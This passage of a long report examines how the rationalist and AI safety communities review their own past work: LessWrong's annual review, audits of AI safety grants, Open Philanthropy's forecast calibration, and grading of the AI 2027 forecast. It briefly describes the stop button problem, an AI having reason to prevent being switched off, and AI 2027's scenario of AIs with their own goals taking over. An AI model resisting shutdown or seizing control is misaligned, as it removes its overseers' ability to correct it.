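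Ryan Greenblatt looked through the fifty winners from 2022. He estimated that about five had taught him something substantial and useful, and another ten had given him a short, handy idea with a name. He might refer to or recommend perhaps twenty. Arnold found these numbers reasonable, though he would have chosen different posts. Greenblatt called the review a "very bad" measure of humanity's overall progress, partly because much of the work happens elsewhere, but he thought it was plausibly better than any other ranking with considerable support.

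Arnold suggested tying the review to a list of open problems. Each problem's owner would announce when someone had solved it, and users could bet beforehand on which posts would contribute to the solution. For a controversial problem, two people who disagree could share ownership, and both would have to accept the solution. This would give the review something close to a resolution rule. Greenblatt replied that he often can't name a clear problem and only thinks that more progress in some area would be good. Strategic advice has the same difficulty, because two people who disagree about pausing AI development might never agree on what would settle the question.

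### The cost of criticism

A nominated post needs one review to qualify for the final vote, which discourages criticism. A user who thinks an unreviewed post is badly wrong would qualify it by writing a critical review, but it may drop out if the user stays silent. The safest tactic is to prepare a criticism and publish it only after someone else has written a favourable review.

The user who pointed this out proposed letting reviewers mark a review as critical, so it wouldn't count towards the requirement. Arnold saw a related problem in that every new review brings the post back to the front page, where people who like it may see it and vote for it. He wasn't sure this needed fixing. Critics of a very popular post may want the attention, though critics of an obscure one mostly don't.

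Another user suggested an "anti-review" to find posts that many people had loved but that turned out to be false or badly confused. The user argued that reviewers currently look for confirmation by asking which posts still seem good, but that anyone testing whether the community believes nonsense should look for the cases most likely to show that it does. The user admitted that an anti-review would have even worse social dynamics than the current review.

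Someone replied that readers can already get such a list by taking the posts with the most karma and removing those that did well in the review. That would be a poor list of errors, because it would mix false posts with old news, announcements, and good posts that nobody remembered to nominate. The published ranking for 2023 contains 214 posts, and 209 posts had a review and a positive total, so apparently about five at most reached the final vote and ended with a total of zero or less. With so few rejections, the review shows which posts people still admire much better than it shows which ones they regret.

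An anti-review would help readers assess strategists by showing influential mistakes next to influential successes. It would need a rule for choosing candidates, such as taking the hundred posts with the most karma each year. Otherwise people could use it to attack authors they already disliked.

### The proposed review of alignment research

In 2020 Arnold raised the idea of a separate review for AI alignment research. It might cover only the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for such research, or also include work and judges from organizations like OpenAI and DeepMind. He was wary of ranking this work because the stakes were higher and researchers disagreed about what counted as progress. He thought a survey might be better, with any list of posts in random order, and that prizes might have to wait a decade or more.

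Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, opposed having forum users judge research from outside their community. He divided the field roughly into people who shared the outlook of MIRI and LessWrong and everyone else. The two groups disagreed about which problems to work on, how to publish, and how much to value theory and experiment. The forum mostly represented the MIRI side. His own centre had about ten graduate students, plus professors and other staff, but he counted only two people there as part of the forum, along with one at OpenAI and one at DeepMind.

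Shah therefore expected one side's ratings of the other side's research to have little to do with how useful the research was. He also expected newcomers to believe the ratings, partly because no other public evaluation of the work existed. He had already met people who wanted to do his centre's kind of research but had absorbed the other side's assumptions, and he thought people rarely change worldviews once they have adopted one. He argued that research on existential risk should be "accountable to reality", and that a forum vote was not a good proxy for that.

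Arnold compared the proposal to GiveWell, which he thought was useful even though it ranks charities by goals that most of them don't share. Shah answered that charities should be accountable to their donors, so a donor's guide has a legitimate role that a forum vote on research does not. Another commenter asked why one school of thought shouldn't announce which papers it found valuable, and argued that anyone who disagreed could present counterarguments. Shah mostly accepted lists of recommendations and was more worried about rankings and reviews. He argued that counterarguments take a long time, and that a non-expert who sees fifty experts on one side and one on the other will reasonably side with the fifty.

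This is a serious objection to using the LessWrong vote as a guide to strategists. Someone who already shares the voters' standards can learn which posts similar people found valuable, but an outsider can't tell from the vote whether those standards are any good. Shah's alternative is hard to apply because most of this research has not yet been tested against reality. Until it is, people have to use human judgment as a proxy, and signed reviews from several schools of thought would at least show where those schools disagree.

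In January 2023 LessWrong asked users to review alignment posts to help work out what a proper alignment review would look like. Shah was still doubtful. He wrote that reviewers would need better judgment than the authors, and he expected them to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. A commenter pointed out that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Shah agreed that he had overstated the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch errors.

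He did see value in detailed reviews, which can show that a paper's evidence is stronger or weaker than it looks. He already gave authors such feedback in private, and estimated that making it public might take ten times as much work because he would have to write for strangers and hold himself to a higher standard. The best evaluations of alignment research may therefore be in private documents that someone choosing an adviser can't read. LessWrong's list of past reviews has no separate review for alignment.

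### Betting on the result

LessWrong has experimented with prediction markets that let people bet on which posts will do well in the review. Traders in a prediction market buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. The markets were meant to keep people interested in the review throughout the year rather than only in winter.

A prediction market on the review has a clear resolution rule because LessWrong publishes the ranking. But traders are predicting a vote, so a trader who is certain that a popular post is false should still bet on it if voters will probably like it. A good record in these markets would show an understanding of LessWrong's users, which is a different skill from forecasting AI developments.

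The prices could still help to test the review. If they accurately predicted the winners a week after publication, the long delay would be changing few opinions. If they moved a lot during the month of discussion, that would suggest the written reviews influence people. A little evidence suggests that the reviews usually don't. The staff member who announced the results for 2024 said that at least one review by Zack Davis had influenced their vote, but that not many reviews had.

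### The EA Forum's decade review

The EA Forum copied the process once, in the winter of 2021–22. The review covered all of the more than 4,000 posts published before 2021 and used the same vote strengths. The organisers defined each strength, from a 9 for a timeless post that the community should build on for years to a −9 for one that had done more harm to effective altruism's intellectual life than almost any other piece of writing. They also offered up to $15,000 in prizes, split equally among top posts, authors who updated their work, and the best reviews.

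Covering a decade at once gave some ideas much longer to succeed or fail, but it also made voting harder. The organisers repeated LessWrong's view that after about a year people are no longer caught up in the excitement but can still remember how an idea affected them. For posts from 2012, voters had to make their best guess. Many had presumably joined the movement later and knew only the old posts that people still recommended, so they could easily overlook posts that had been influential and wrong.

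A post needed only one positive vote to be nominated, and the forum had 573 nominated posts by the last day of nominations. One user asked the organisers to add every past winner of the forum's own prize automatically. They declined, reasoning that a winning post nobody thought to nominate probably hadn't had much impact. That may be true, but adding the winners would have shown how many prizes had gone to posts that readers no longer valued.

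Another user wanted to write a detailed criticism of a nominated post, but only if it had received more than a couple of upvotes. The forum didn't show reviewers the preliminary vote totals, so the user couldn't tell whether the criticism was worth the effort.

The collection also had gaps. One user complained that the forum contained a lot of discussion about the effective altruism community, while much of the actual research was on other websites. Volunteers copied some of this research to the forum during the review. Three of the new posts had not been nominated during the nominations phase, so nobody could review or vote on them until an organiser added them by hand.

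## How AI safety funders have reviewed their past grants

Public reviews of AI safety grants are rare, although a funder's grants are easier to list than a writer's claims because each has a recipient, an amount and a date. A reader with a complete list can see which grants a review left out. The two fullest cases are the Long-Term Future Fund, whose 2018–2019 grants an outsider reviewed in 2021, and Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), whose staff score their own predictions about grants.

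### Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations for work on catastrophic risks and the far future, including many small AI safety projects. It belongs to EA Funds, the donation service associated with CEA. In its first two rounds, it gave mostly to established organisations and gave little explanation for its grants. New managers then made more grants, backed more speculative projects, and published much longer explanations. Readers fiercely criticised some of these grants.

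Nuño Sempere, who works on forecasting and evaluation, reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 grant rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). By then the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He tried to judge each grant by the purpose the fund had given for it. He relied almost entirely on public information, briefly searching Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient. He wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a fifth of the effort, and to see how much an outsider could learn without asking anyone.

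| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. He doesn't name them, but one is probably the fund's April 2019 grant to Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review.

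Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found it a little disappointing. His table gives higher figures, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) doing at least as well as expected and receiving 41% of the money. Adding the five omitted grants to the totals lowers these shares to 39% and 33%, so he may have included them in his estimate.

The real rate could also be much higher, at 17 out of 23 (74%) if all six grants in the last category succeeded. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

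Even an exact success rate would be weak evidence of whether donors got good value. The fund practises what its supporters call hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that may well fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously. Suppose 22 of the 23 grants produced one unit of good each and the last produced 100. That grant would account for 82% of the total, but the table would list it only as "more successful than expected". Sempere thought the modest success rate might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk, while one reader's first reaction was that results this positive meant it was taking too little. The table can't settle this because it has no category for extraordinary success.

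People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better, which could be useful for a funder to know. But a fund that relied heavily on this pattern would miss newcomers and people who can't afford to start without pay.

Sempere also wrote a longer version that evaluates the recipients one by one. He shared it with some of the fund's members, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He decided not to publish it because recipients might find a verdict unfair or stressful, a bad review might lead others to treat them poorly, and his judgments were speculative enough that some would be wrong. The public version includes two worked examples, so readers can't check the reasoning behind the other 21 verdicts.

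### From a written rationale to a verdict

One of the two examples is a grant of $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment. In its April 2019 rationale, the fund called video a valuable medium and said Miles was the only person in the field who had worked seriously at getting better at it. His own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and the ones he made for Computerphile, a popular computing channel, often passed 100,000.

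Two years later, Sempere counted nine new videos on Miles's channel, with an average of 107,000 views each, or about 963,000 in total. Assuming one such grant a year, he estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, though two grants of $39,000 would work out to 8 cents. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from viewers through Patreon and probably some advertising money, so the fund deserved only part of the credit. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap, and he rated the grant more successful than expected.

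The fund wanted people to understand AI risk and act on it, not just watch the videos. Sempere acknowledged that the deciding question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was uncertain and hard to measure. In a forum discussion three years later, someone said they knew people who credited Miles's videos for their decision to work on AI safety. This is encouraging, but nobody has counted these people or knows how many would have entered the field anyway.

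The other example is $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for effective altruists and people interested in improving their reasoning. Sempere doesn't read Russian, so in this case he did contact the organiser, who reported that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020. The centre then became financially independent and moved online, with 100–120 registrations a week. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected.

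In its rationale, the fund worried that it knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from this community, though it thought the language barrier might explain that. Beyond the centre's survival, it hoped a stronger connection would help people and ideas move from Russia to the groups working on long-term risks. Sempere doesn't say in his public verdict whether any did. He concluded only that the case for the centre's impact looked much as it had three years earlier, which means the grant had kept the centre going but provided little evidence about whether the original idea was right.

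### The $100,000 video game

The next public argument about the fund's results began with a $100,000 grant, approved in July 2022, for a company called Lone Pine Games to develop and market a game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing a goal may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) reported searching for the game almost two years after the grant was approved and finding no mention of it online.

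The grant's main evaluator accepted in the comments on *Review of Past Grants* that the developer did not seem to have done much with the money, which made the grant "bad in-retrospect", and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He still defended funding this kind of project, noting that most early-stage projects produce nothing and that he thought games were a promising way to explain safety ideas. The fund had made the grant when money was unusually plentiful, partly because of FTX, and good projects were hard to find.

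A mistakes page would rarely contain such a direct admission about a named grant. But this one appeared only because a stranger went looking, and anyone who missed the thread would not know about it.

Another respondent from the fund said that, as safeguards, recipients sign an agreement and send progress reports every six months. The fund had not split this grant into stages, which the respondent thought in hindsight might have been a good idea. For a similar grant today, the fund would probably tie payments to concrete results, but agreeing on the criteria can double the time it takes to assess an application. The respondent believed the developer had put in the promised hours, and was reluctant to reclaim money when nobody had defined satisfactory progress beforehand.

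Commenters then disagreed about whether even a successful game would have achieved anything. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days and explained the ideas well. Years after its release, one commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and put its traceable long-term impact at about zero. The evaluator knew several people who had learned safety ideas from it and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000, which was more than the whole disputed grant. Someone else recalled that the game had made a later book on AI risk easier to absorb.

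The case is also poor evidence about the fund as a whole. Nicolae mentioned other disappointing grants, including some he considered worse, but chose this one because it surprised him. The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, lists 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out, so the game accounts for less than 1% of the money. Sempere's method was better in this respect because he started with two complete rounds and said how many grants he left out.

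An outsider couldn't fully apply his method to the later period because 52 recipients, with grants worth $1.41 million, had asked the Long-Term Future Fund not to publish reports about them. The fund can also make anonymous grants, as it did in its *May 2021* (2021) grant round. There can be good reasons for this, but a reader can't look up a project's results without knowing what the project was.

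### Giving What We Can's evaluations

*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), by Giving What We Can, reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund and what is now called the Emerging Challenges Fund. The second fund is run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and supports larger projects whose purpose is easier for ordinary donors to understand. Giving What We Can recommended both funds and decided to split the budget of its own catastrophic risks fund equally between them.

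According to one review, the Long-Term Future Fund had good applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. But it needed to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster, because applications had increased far beyond what its staff could handle. Poor records make later reviews harder, since a reviewer can't compare a result with expectations that nobody wrote down.

*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) shows how little evidence the recommendations rested on. Townsend's team spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, and only part of that time went into evaluation. The team had partial or full access to the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants, and partial information about the fund's own grants. It saw only one project that Longview had seriously considered and turned down, which makes it hard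 to assess how well Longview selects projects, because good selection depends as much on rejecting bad projects as on finding good ones.

Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, which Townsend disclosed near the start. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its public communications. It handed over the communications partway through the evaluation. Both organisations also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

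Townsend mostly assessed how Longview makes decisions: whom it consults, whether it writes down how a project is supposed to help, and whether it asks who else would fund it. He didn't rely on results, because the fund was new and many of its grants went to projects that someone else would have supported anyway, so a recipient's success might have little to do with Longview's money. He also noted that experts often disagree about whether a given grant in this field does good or harm.

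A careful process is some reason for confidence, but both funds could follow excellent procedures while relying on the same wrong assumption about AI, and the evaluation would not reveal it. Giving What We Can also based its recommendation on finding no clearly better option for donors concerned about catastrophic risks, and it had not yet examined at least one obvious competitor.

### Open Philanthropy's scored predictions

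In early 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff began attaching probabilities to events related to their grants, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. When an employee recommends a grant, the internal write-up has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a deadline. The employee later marks each prediction true, false or "not assessed", and a database calculates how well individuals and teams have done.

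*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the results up to March 16, 2022. Staff had made 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 were ready for scoring. Of these, 382 had come true, 361 had not, 115 were marked "not assessed" and 487 were overdue. The accuracy figures therefore cover 743 predictions, or 55% of those ready for scoring.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share |
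|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated except above 90%, and possibly between 70 and 80%. The table's 70–80% row includes forecasts of exactly 80% but not exactly 70%. In a slide deck from the same month, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), he notes that predictions cluster on round numbers and on 25% and 75%. Most forecasts in that row were therefore probably 75% or 80%, and only 69% came true, which is a larger error than the row's label suggests.

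A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post pointed out that small errors at both ends of the scale were all in the direction of overconfidence. Prieto agreed and fitted a line through the ten groups. Perfect forecasting would give a slope of 1. He estimated a slope between 0.77 and just under 1, which he took as evidence that staff were somewhat overconfident overall.

The average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Statisticians can split the score into three parts:

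Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, which here was about half the time. Miscalibration was tiny. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. The staff achieved about 15% of the maximum possible score of 0.25. They judged their own uncertainty fairly well but had only a limited ability to tell which grants would hit their targets.

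Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, suspected that the reason was lack of effort. People can improve their calibration by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but better resolution requires research, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Untrained participants in a well-known forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, and Metaculus users together scored 0.150, though on very different questions and with the chance to update their answers. One purpose of the practice was to improve accuracy over time, but according to the slides, this did not seem to have happened yet.

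Staff usually graded their own predictions, which Prieto lists first among the possible sources of bias. The unscored predictions could also distort the result. Many concern grants that Open Philanthropy might renew, and staff score those only when they write up the renewal. If the 487 overdue predictions were no more accurate than answering 50% every time, the overall score would rise to about 0.23. They might equally be more accurate than average, since funders tend to renew grants that went well.

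Prieto doesn't report what share of the predictions concerned AI, and none of the seven examples in his post mentions it. He reports that three quarters of the focus areas he analysed scored better than 0.25. AI may or may not have been one of them, so readers can learn almost nothing from the results about how well the funder predicts the outcomes of its AI grants.

They are also getting old. A web search found no accuracy report later than the one from 2022. Only 13% of the predictions had deadlines four or more years away, so at least a thousand more have probably reached their deadlines since then. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for outside forecasting projects on March 30, 2026, but its grantmakers still often make predictions about their own grants. The funder already has the database, so an update that separated AI grants from the rest would take little work compared with any new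 evaluation. Since the 2022 report, GiveWell has done a similar check on 198 of its own forecasts.

### Why funders publish so few reviews

Like CEA, funders most readily mention limited staff time. In *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, Webster (2026) called staff time a key bottleneck at Coefficient Giving. In the discussion of *Review of Past Grants*, someone apparently involved with the Long-Term Future Fund said that better public retrospectives would be among their top priorities if they had more time. Reviewing old grants takes time away from evaluating new ones, whose applicants are waiting for an answer.

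The cost looks more manageable as a share of the money granted. One participant suggested that a fund giving away $1 million a year could spend 2% on an outside evaluator, or $60,000 for three years of grants, which would buy four to six months of work. At the fund's actual scale in 2022–2023, 2% is about $240,000, enough for at least 16 months of work at the same rate. Another participant thought 2–8% was reasonable but doubted that funders would want to pay it.

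Harm to recipients is harder to fix with money. When GiveWell finds an error in its estimate of vitamin A deficiency, only its own reputation suffers. But if an AI safety funder backs a two-person project that fails, an honest explanation may be that one of them was bad at the job. Publishing that could end the person's career over a judgment that might be wrong. It would also discourage others from applying, or from being frank with the funder about how their projects are going. Open Philanthropy's staff learn most of their results directly from recipients, and Prieto worried that outside scorers could damage these relationships by asking recipients for too much.

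This argument is a good reason to leave out names and details, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. Secrecy also protects the funder, because it hides the funder's bad choices along with the recipient's bad performance. Outsiders can't tell how much a funder is protecting recipients and how much it is protecting itself.

Grants can also take years to judge. A researcher may need two years to publish anything, and other people may need five more to find out whether the work was useful. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge. The organisation may also have changed by the time results come in. Readers of Sempere's review pointed out that the fund was quite different in 2021 from what it had been in 2018, so even a fully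 accurate assessment of the old grants would be a doubtful guide to where to donate next.

Reviewers also have to estimate what would have happened without the grant. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, includes this among the uncertain judgments on which the funder's decisions depend. Staff can forecast outcomes with and without the grant, but they can check only the forecast for the scenario that happens. If Miles would have made seven of his nine videos on viewer donations, the grant produced only two additional videos.

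Rejected applicants could provide a partial answer. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 37% of applications in 2022–2023, so it must have turned down more than 500. A reviewer could check how many of the projects that just missed the cutoff went ahead anyway. The comparison would be rough, because the fund presumably had reasons to prefer the projects it funded, though near the cutoff those reasons are often slight. If most of the narrowly rejected projects found other money and did fine, the grants the fund narrowly approved probably made less difference than they appear to have.

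### Audits, totals and consent

Participants in the discussion of *Review of Past Grants* suggested ways to make reviews less work. One was to automatically send each recipient a form that quotes the original application and asks how well the project met its aims. Someone would then check a random sample of the answers, because self-assessments tend to be generous. Another participant doubted that this would make self-assessments trustworthy, and preferred outside reviews even if they only recorded whether each project had happened.

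Random selection would also help with reviews by outsiders. A reviewer who examined 40 of the 327 grants from 2022–2023, chosen at random, could estimate the share that met their aims to within about 15 percentage points. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish a fund where a quarter of projects meet their aims from one where two thirds do. Nobody could accuse the reviewer of picking the grants that sound silliest, or the fund of picking its favourites. A sample of 40 could easily miss the one or two huge successes that justify hits-based giving, so the fund should also list what it considers its best results, and an outsider should check those separately.

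The fund could publish only totals, as Sempere did, and keep the individual verdicts private. This protects recipients reasonably well, though in a small round readers may guess who is behind a bad result. Readers would also have to trust whoever assigned the verdicts. A second reviewer could regrade a random sample from the private file and publish only how often the two reviewers agreed.

Some recipients would accept more openness than that. After Sempere explained why he was keeping his longer version private, a 2019 recipient offered to have their own evaluation published. Funders could ask for permission to publish evaluations when they make a grant, before anyone knows the results. If they ask afterwards, recipients with good results will be the most willing to agree.

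Someone also proposed that funders label their long shots in advance. If each grant had a label and a rough probability, readers could check whether projects given a one-in-ten chance of great success succeed about that often. But even if that probability were exactly right, a fund would have about a 12% chance of seeing no great successes in 20 such grants.

### Two hires and a wrong strategy

Prieto's slides include a sample forecast that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had an 80% chance of hiring at least two postdoctoral researchers by July 1, 2022. Anyone with a staff list can resolve this forecast, and it is useful to a funder because the institute can't do the research without hiring. But it doesn't help the funder judge whether the research is worth doing.

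Suppose a funder pays for two new analysts at a group that wants a particular AI law. The funder gives the hiring an 80% chance, and thinks that with the analysts in place the law has a 30% chance of passing because of their work. If it passes, there is some probability q that it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 100 units, and otherwise it increases the risk by the same amount, perhaps by moving development to less careful countries. The expected benefit is

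0.8 × 0.3 × [100q − 100(1 − q)] = 0.24 × (200q − 100)

The grant is worth 4.8 units if q is 60% and −4.8 if q is 40%. Raising the hiring probability from 80% to 90% changes these figures to 5.4 and −5.4, so hiring successfully makes the grant worse when the strategy is wrong. The funder could forecast hiring perfectly for decades without learning anything about q.

Prieto also quotes some predictions that come closer to testing the strategy, such as an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew a grant and a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the recipient's work is "very good" after two years. But the first depends on the funder's own later opinion, and the second on an expert the funder chose, who may share its assumptions. Both predictions could therefore come true for years even if the funder's view of AI were mistaken.

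Open Philanthropy's largest early grant to an AI company illustrates the difference between the two kinds of question. In 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who by then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It could easily have forecast whether Karnofsky would take his seat, or how many safety researchers OpenAI would employ by 2020. But judging the grant requires estimating how OpenAI would have behaved without it, and whether the support made the company more careful or mainly more respectable. People who know the history well could reach opposite conclusions.

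Prieto acknowledged in his slides that good foresight is not the same as good decisions, partly because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. He wrote that some colleagues saw little value in predictions so disconnected from their decisions. Readers of the forum copy worried that staff would choose easy or unimportant questions, and one suggested having a colleague read each write-up and set the questions instead. Open Philanthropy was already trying something like this in 2022, but Prieto thought it would be hard to expand because the person setting the questions needs a lot of confidential background.

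He also wondered whether staff should spend less time on predictions about single grants and more on broad questions of strategy. For the AI law, that would mean asking whether companies will move their research abroad within three years of its passage, or whether the law's authors will still support it by then. Such questions take longer to resolve and would be far fewer, so the calibration table would be much less impressive. But a wrong forecast could give the funder a reason to change what it funds.

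## How the authors of AI 2027 graded their own forecast

Open Philanthropy's staff mostly forecast small events connected with single grants. *AI 2027* makes a much bigger forecast. It tells a story, with dates, in which AI goes from unreliable office assistants to machines far smarter than people by the end of 2027. Ten months after publication, its authors compared the opening chapters with what had happened.

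The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a story like this once before. Its success is one reason people took *AI 2027* seriously.

### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It sketches one possible course of events for each year from 2022 to 2026. He told Collier (2026), in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had guessed what the first year would look like, guessed the next year from there, and so on. He never expected every detail to come true.

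He got the main technical steps right. He expected developers to have language models write "notes to self" before answering, and to combine several models into "bureaucracies" in which one model calls on another or checks its work. Developers now use both techniques, which they call chain of thought and agents. He also expected that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough revenue to cover their training costs within about a year. He foresaw American restrictions on chip exports to China, but expected them in 2024, and they came in 2022.

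His mistakes were mostly about society and industry. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda, with political groups eventually retreating to separate versions of the internet. He thought new chip factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, and that companies would train AI agents on games like Diplomacy. He also underestimated how many people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions and now puts the number in the billions.

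Jonny Spicer went through the essay more systematically in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He pulled out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged each one:

| Year | Claims | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Spicer's own totals for the last two columns are each one too low.)

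Spicer judged 54% of the claims clearly right, with the share falling from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024. That is impressive for a story written in 2021, especially since he rated every claim he marked wrong as at least moderately difficult. But he spent only about an hour judging the claims, mostly by intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had been working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027* since early 2024. Lifland did not check every score or endorse all of them, but his involvement makes the review less independent than it looks.

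Nobody seems to have graded another forecaster's writing from 2021 in the same way, so there is no good baseline for Kokotajlo's score. Spicer mentions that Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness in an earlier study, while Kokotajlo averaged 1.43. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair.

Many of the claims are also hard to resolve. One of the 35 is that in 2022 "the hype is building". Kokotajlo told Collier that his claims about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to show how wrong he had been. He also said he had basically missed on propaganda, but he thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. His prediction that a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly written by AI was easier to check, and neither he nor Collier could remember this happening.

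Many of the 19 correct claims follow from one judgment, that language models would keep improving and companies would build products around them, so they are not 19 independent successes. Kokotajlo deserves credit for making that judgment early and working out its consequences well. He thinks he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

### From the old record to the new scenario

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI about a year after writing the essay, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the writer Scott Alexander introduced it on Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing AI 2027*. He began with the 2021 essay and said of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right." In the next paragraph he took this back and listed three errors, including one about propaganda. Alexander had helped write the new scenario, so the endorsement came from a member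 of the team. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a later comparison by an outsider, similarly cites the essay to show that Kokotajlo's credibility as a forecaster "is not trivial".

Kokotajlo told Collier that the 2021 essay's record should count for something in judging *AI 2027*, but not an unlimited amount. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead, which makes the forecast easier, but it covers more technological changes, which makes it harder. The 2021 essay describes several years of fairly ordinary progress, and *AI 2027* does the same until early 2027.

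After that, AI systems take over coding and then the rest of AI research, and each generation builds a smarter one, as Lifland explains in an interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. China steals the leading American company's model. By December 2027 there is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the AIs have developed goals of their own and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and gets its AIs under control. The success of the 2021 essay doesn't test whether events like these would happen.

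The authors also expected events to run somewhat behind their story. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI abilities had moved to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and a co-author described it the same way in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Because they expected slower progress than the story shows but attached no probabilities to the numbers they later graded, it is hard to decide what result would count against them, and readers can't calculate a Brier score.

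### The pace multiplier

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), posted in February 2026, asks how fast AI is progressing relative to the story. The authors express the answer as a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In the simplest case,

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality takes to reach it

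In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April, when *AI 2027* came out, and reached $500 billion in October. The increase took about six months instead of the two to three in the scenario, so the actual pace was between a third and a half of the predicted one. Lifland later said the authors' score for valuation was 44%.

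The main results were:

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | A rising speed-up through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about what the authors had thought it was at the start |
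| Computing power | Several measures of growth | Mostly on pace |
| 80% time horizon for coding | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the curve |

The SWE-bench prediction was the clearest miss. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score would rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5 and was still only 81% at the end of the year. Later in February, OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench as a good measure of coding ability because some test cases were faulty and models had seen some of the problems in training. The slow rise in scores may therefore be a poor guide to how fast coding ability was improving.

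The computing results have a large gap. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They say their uncertainty is extremely wide, since companies rarely disclose the figures.

### Fifteen predictions, several averages

The authors averaged the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories. This gave 58–66%, depending on the type of average, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

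The difference comes largely from computing power, which is the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, which is roughly what "mostly on pace" suggests, the other eight would have averaged only

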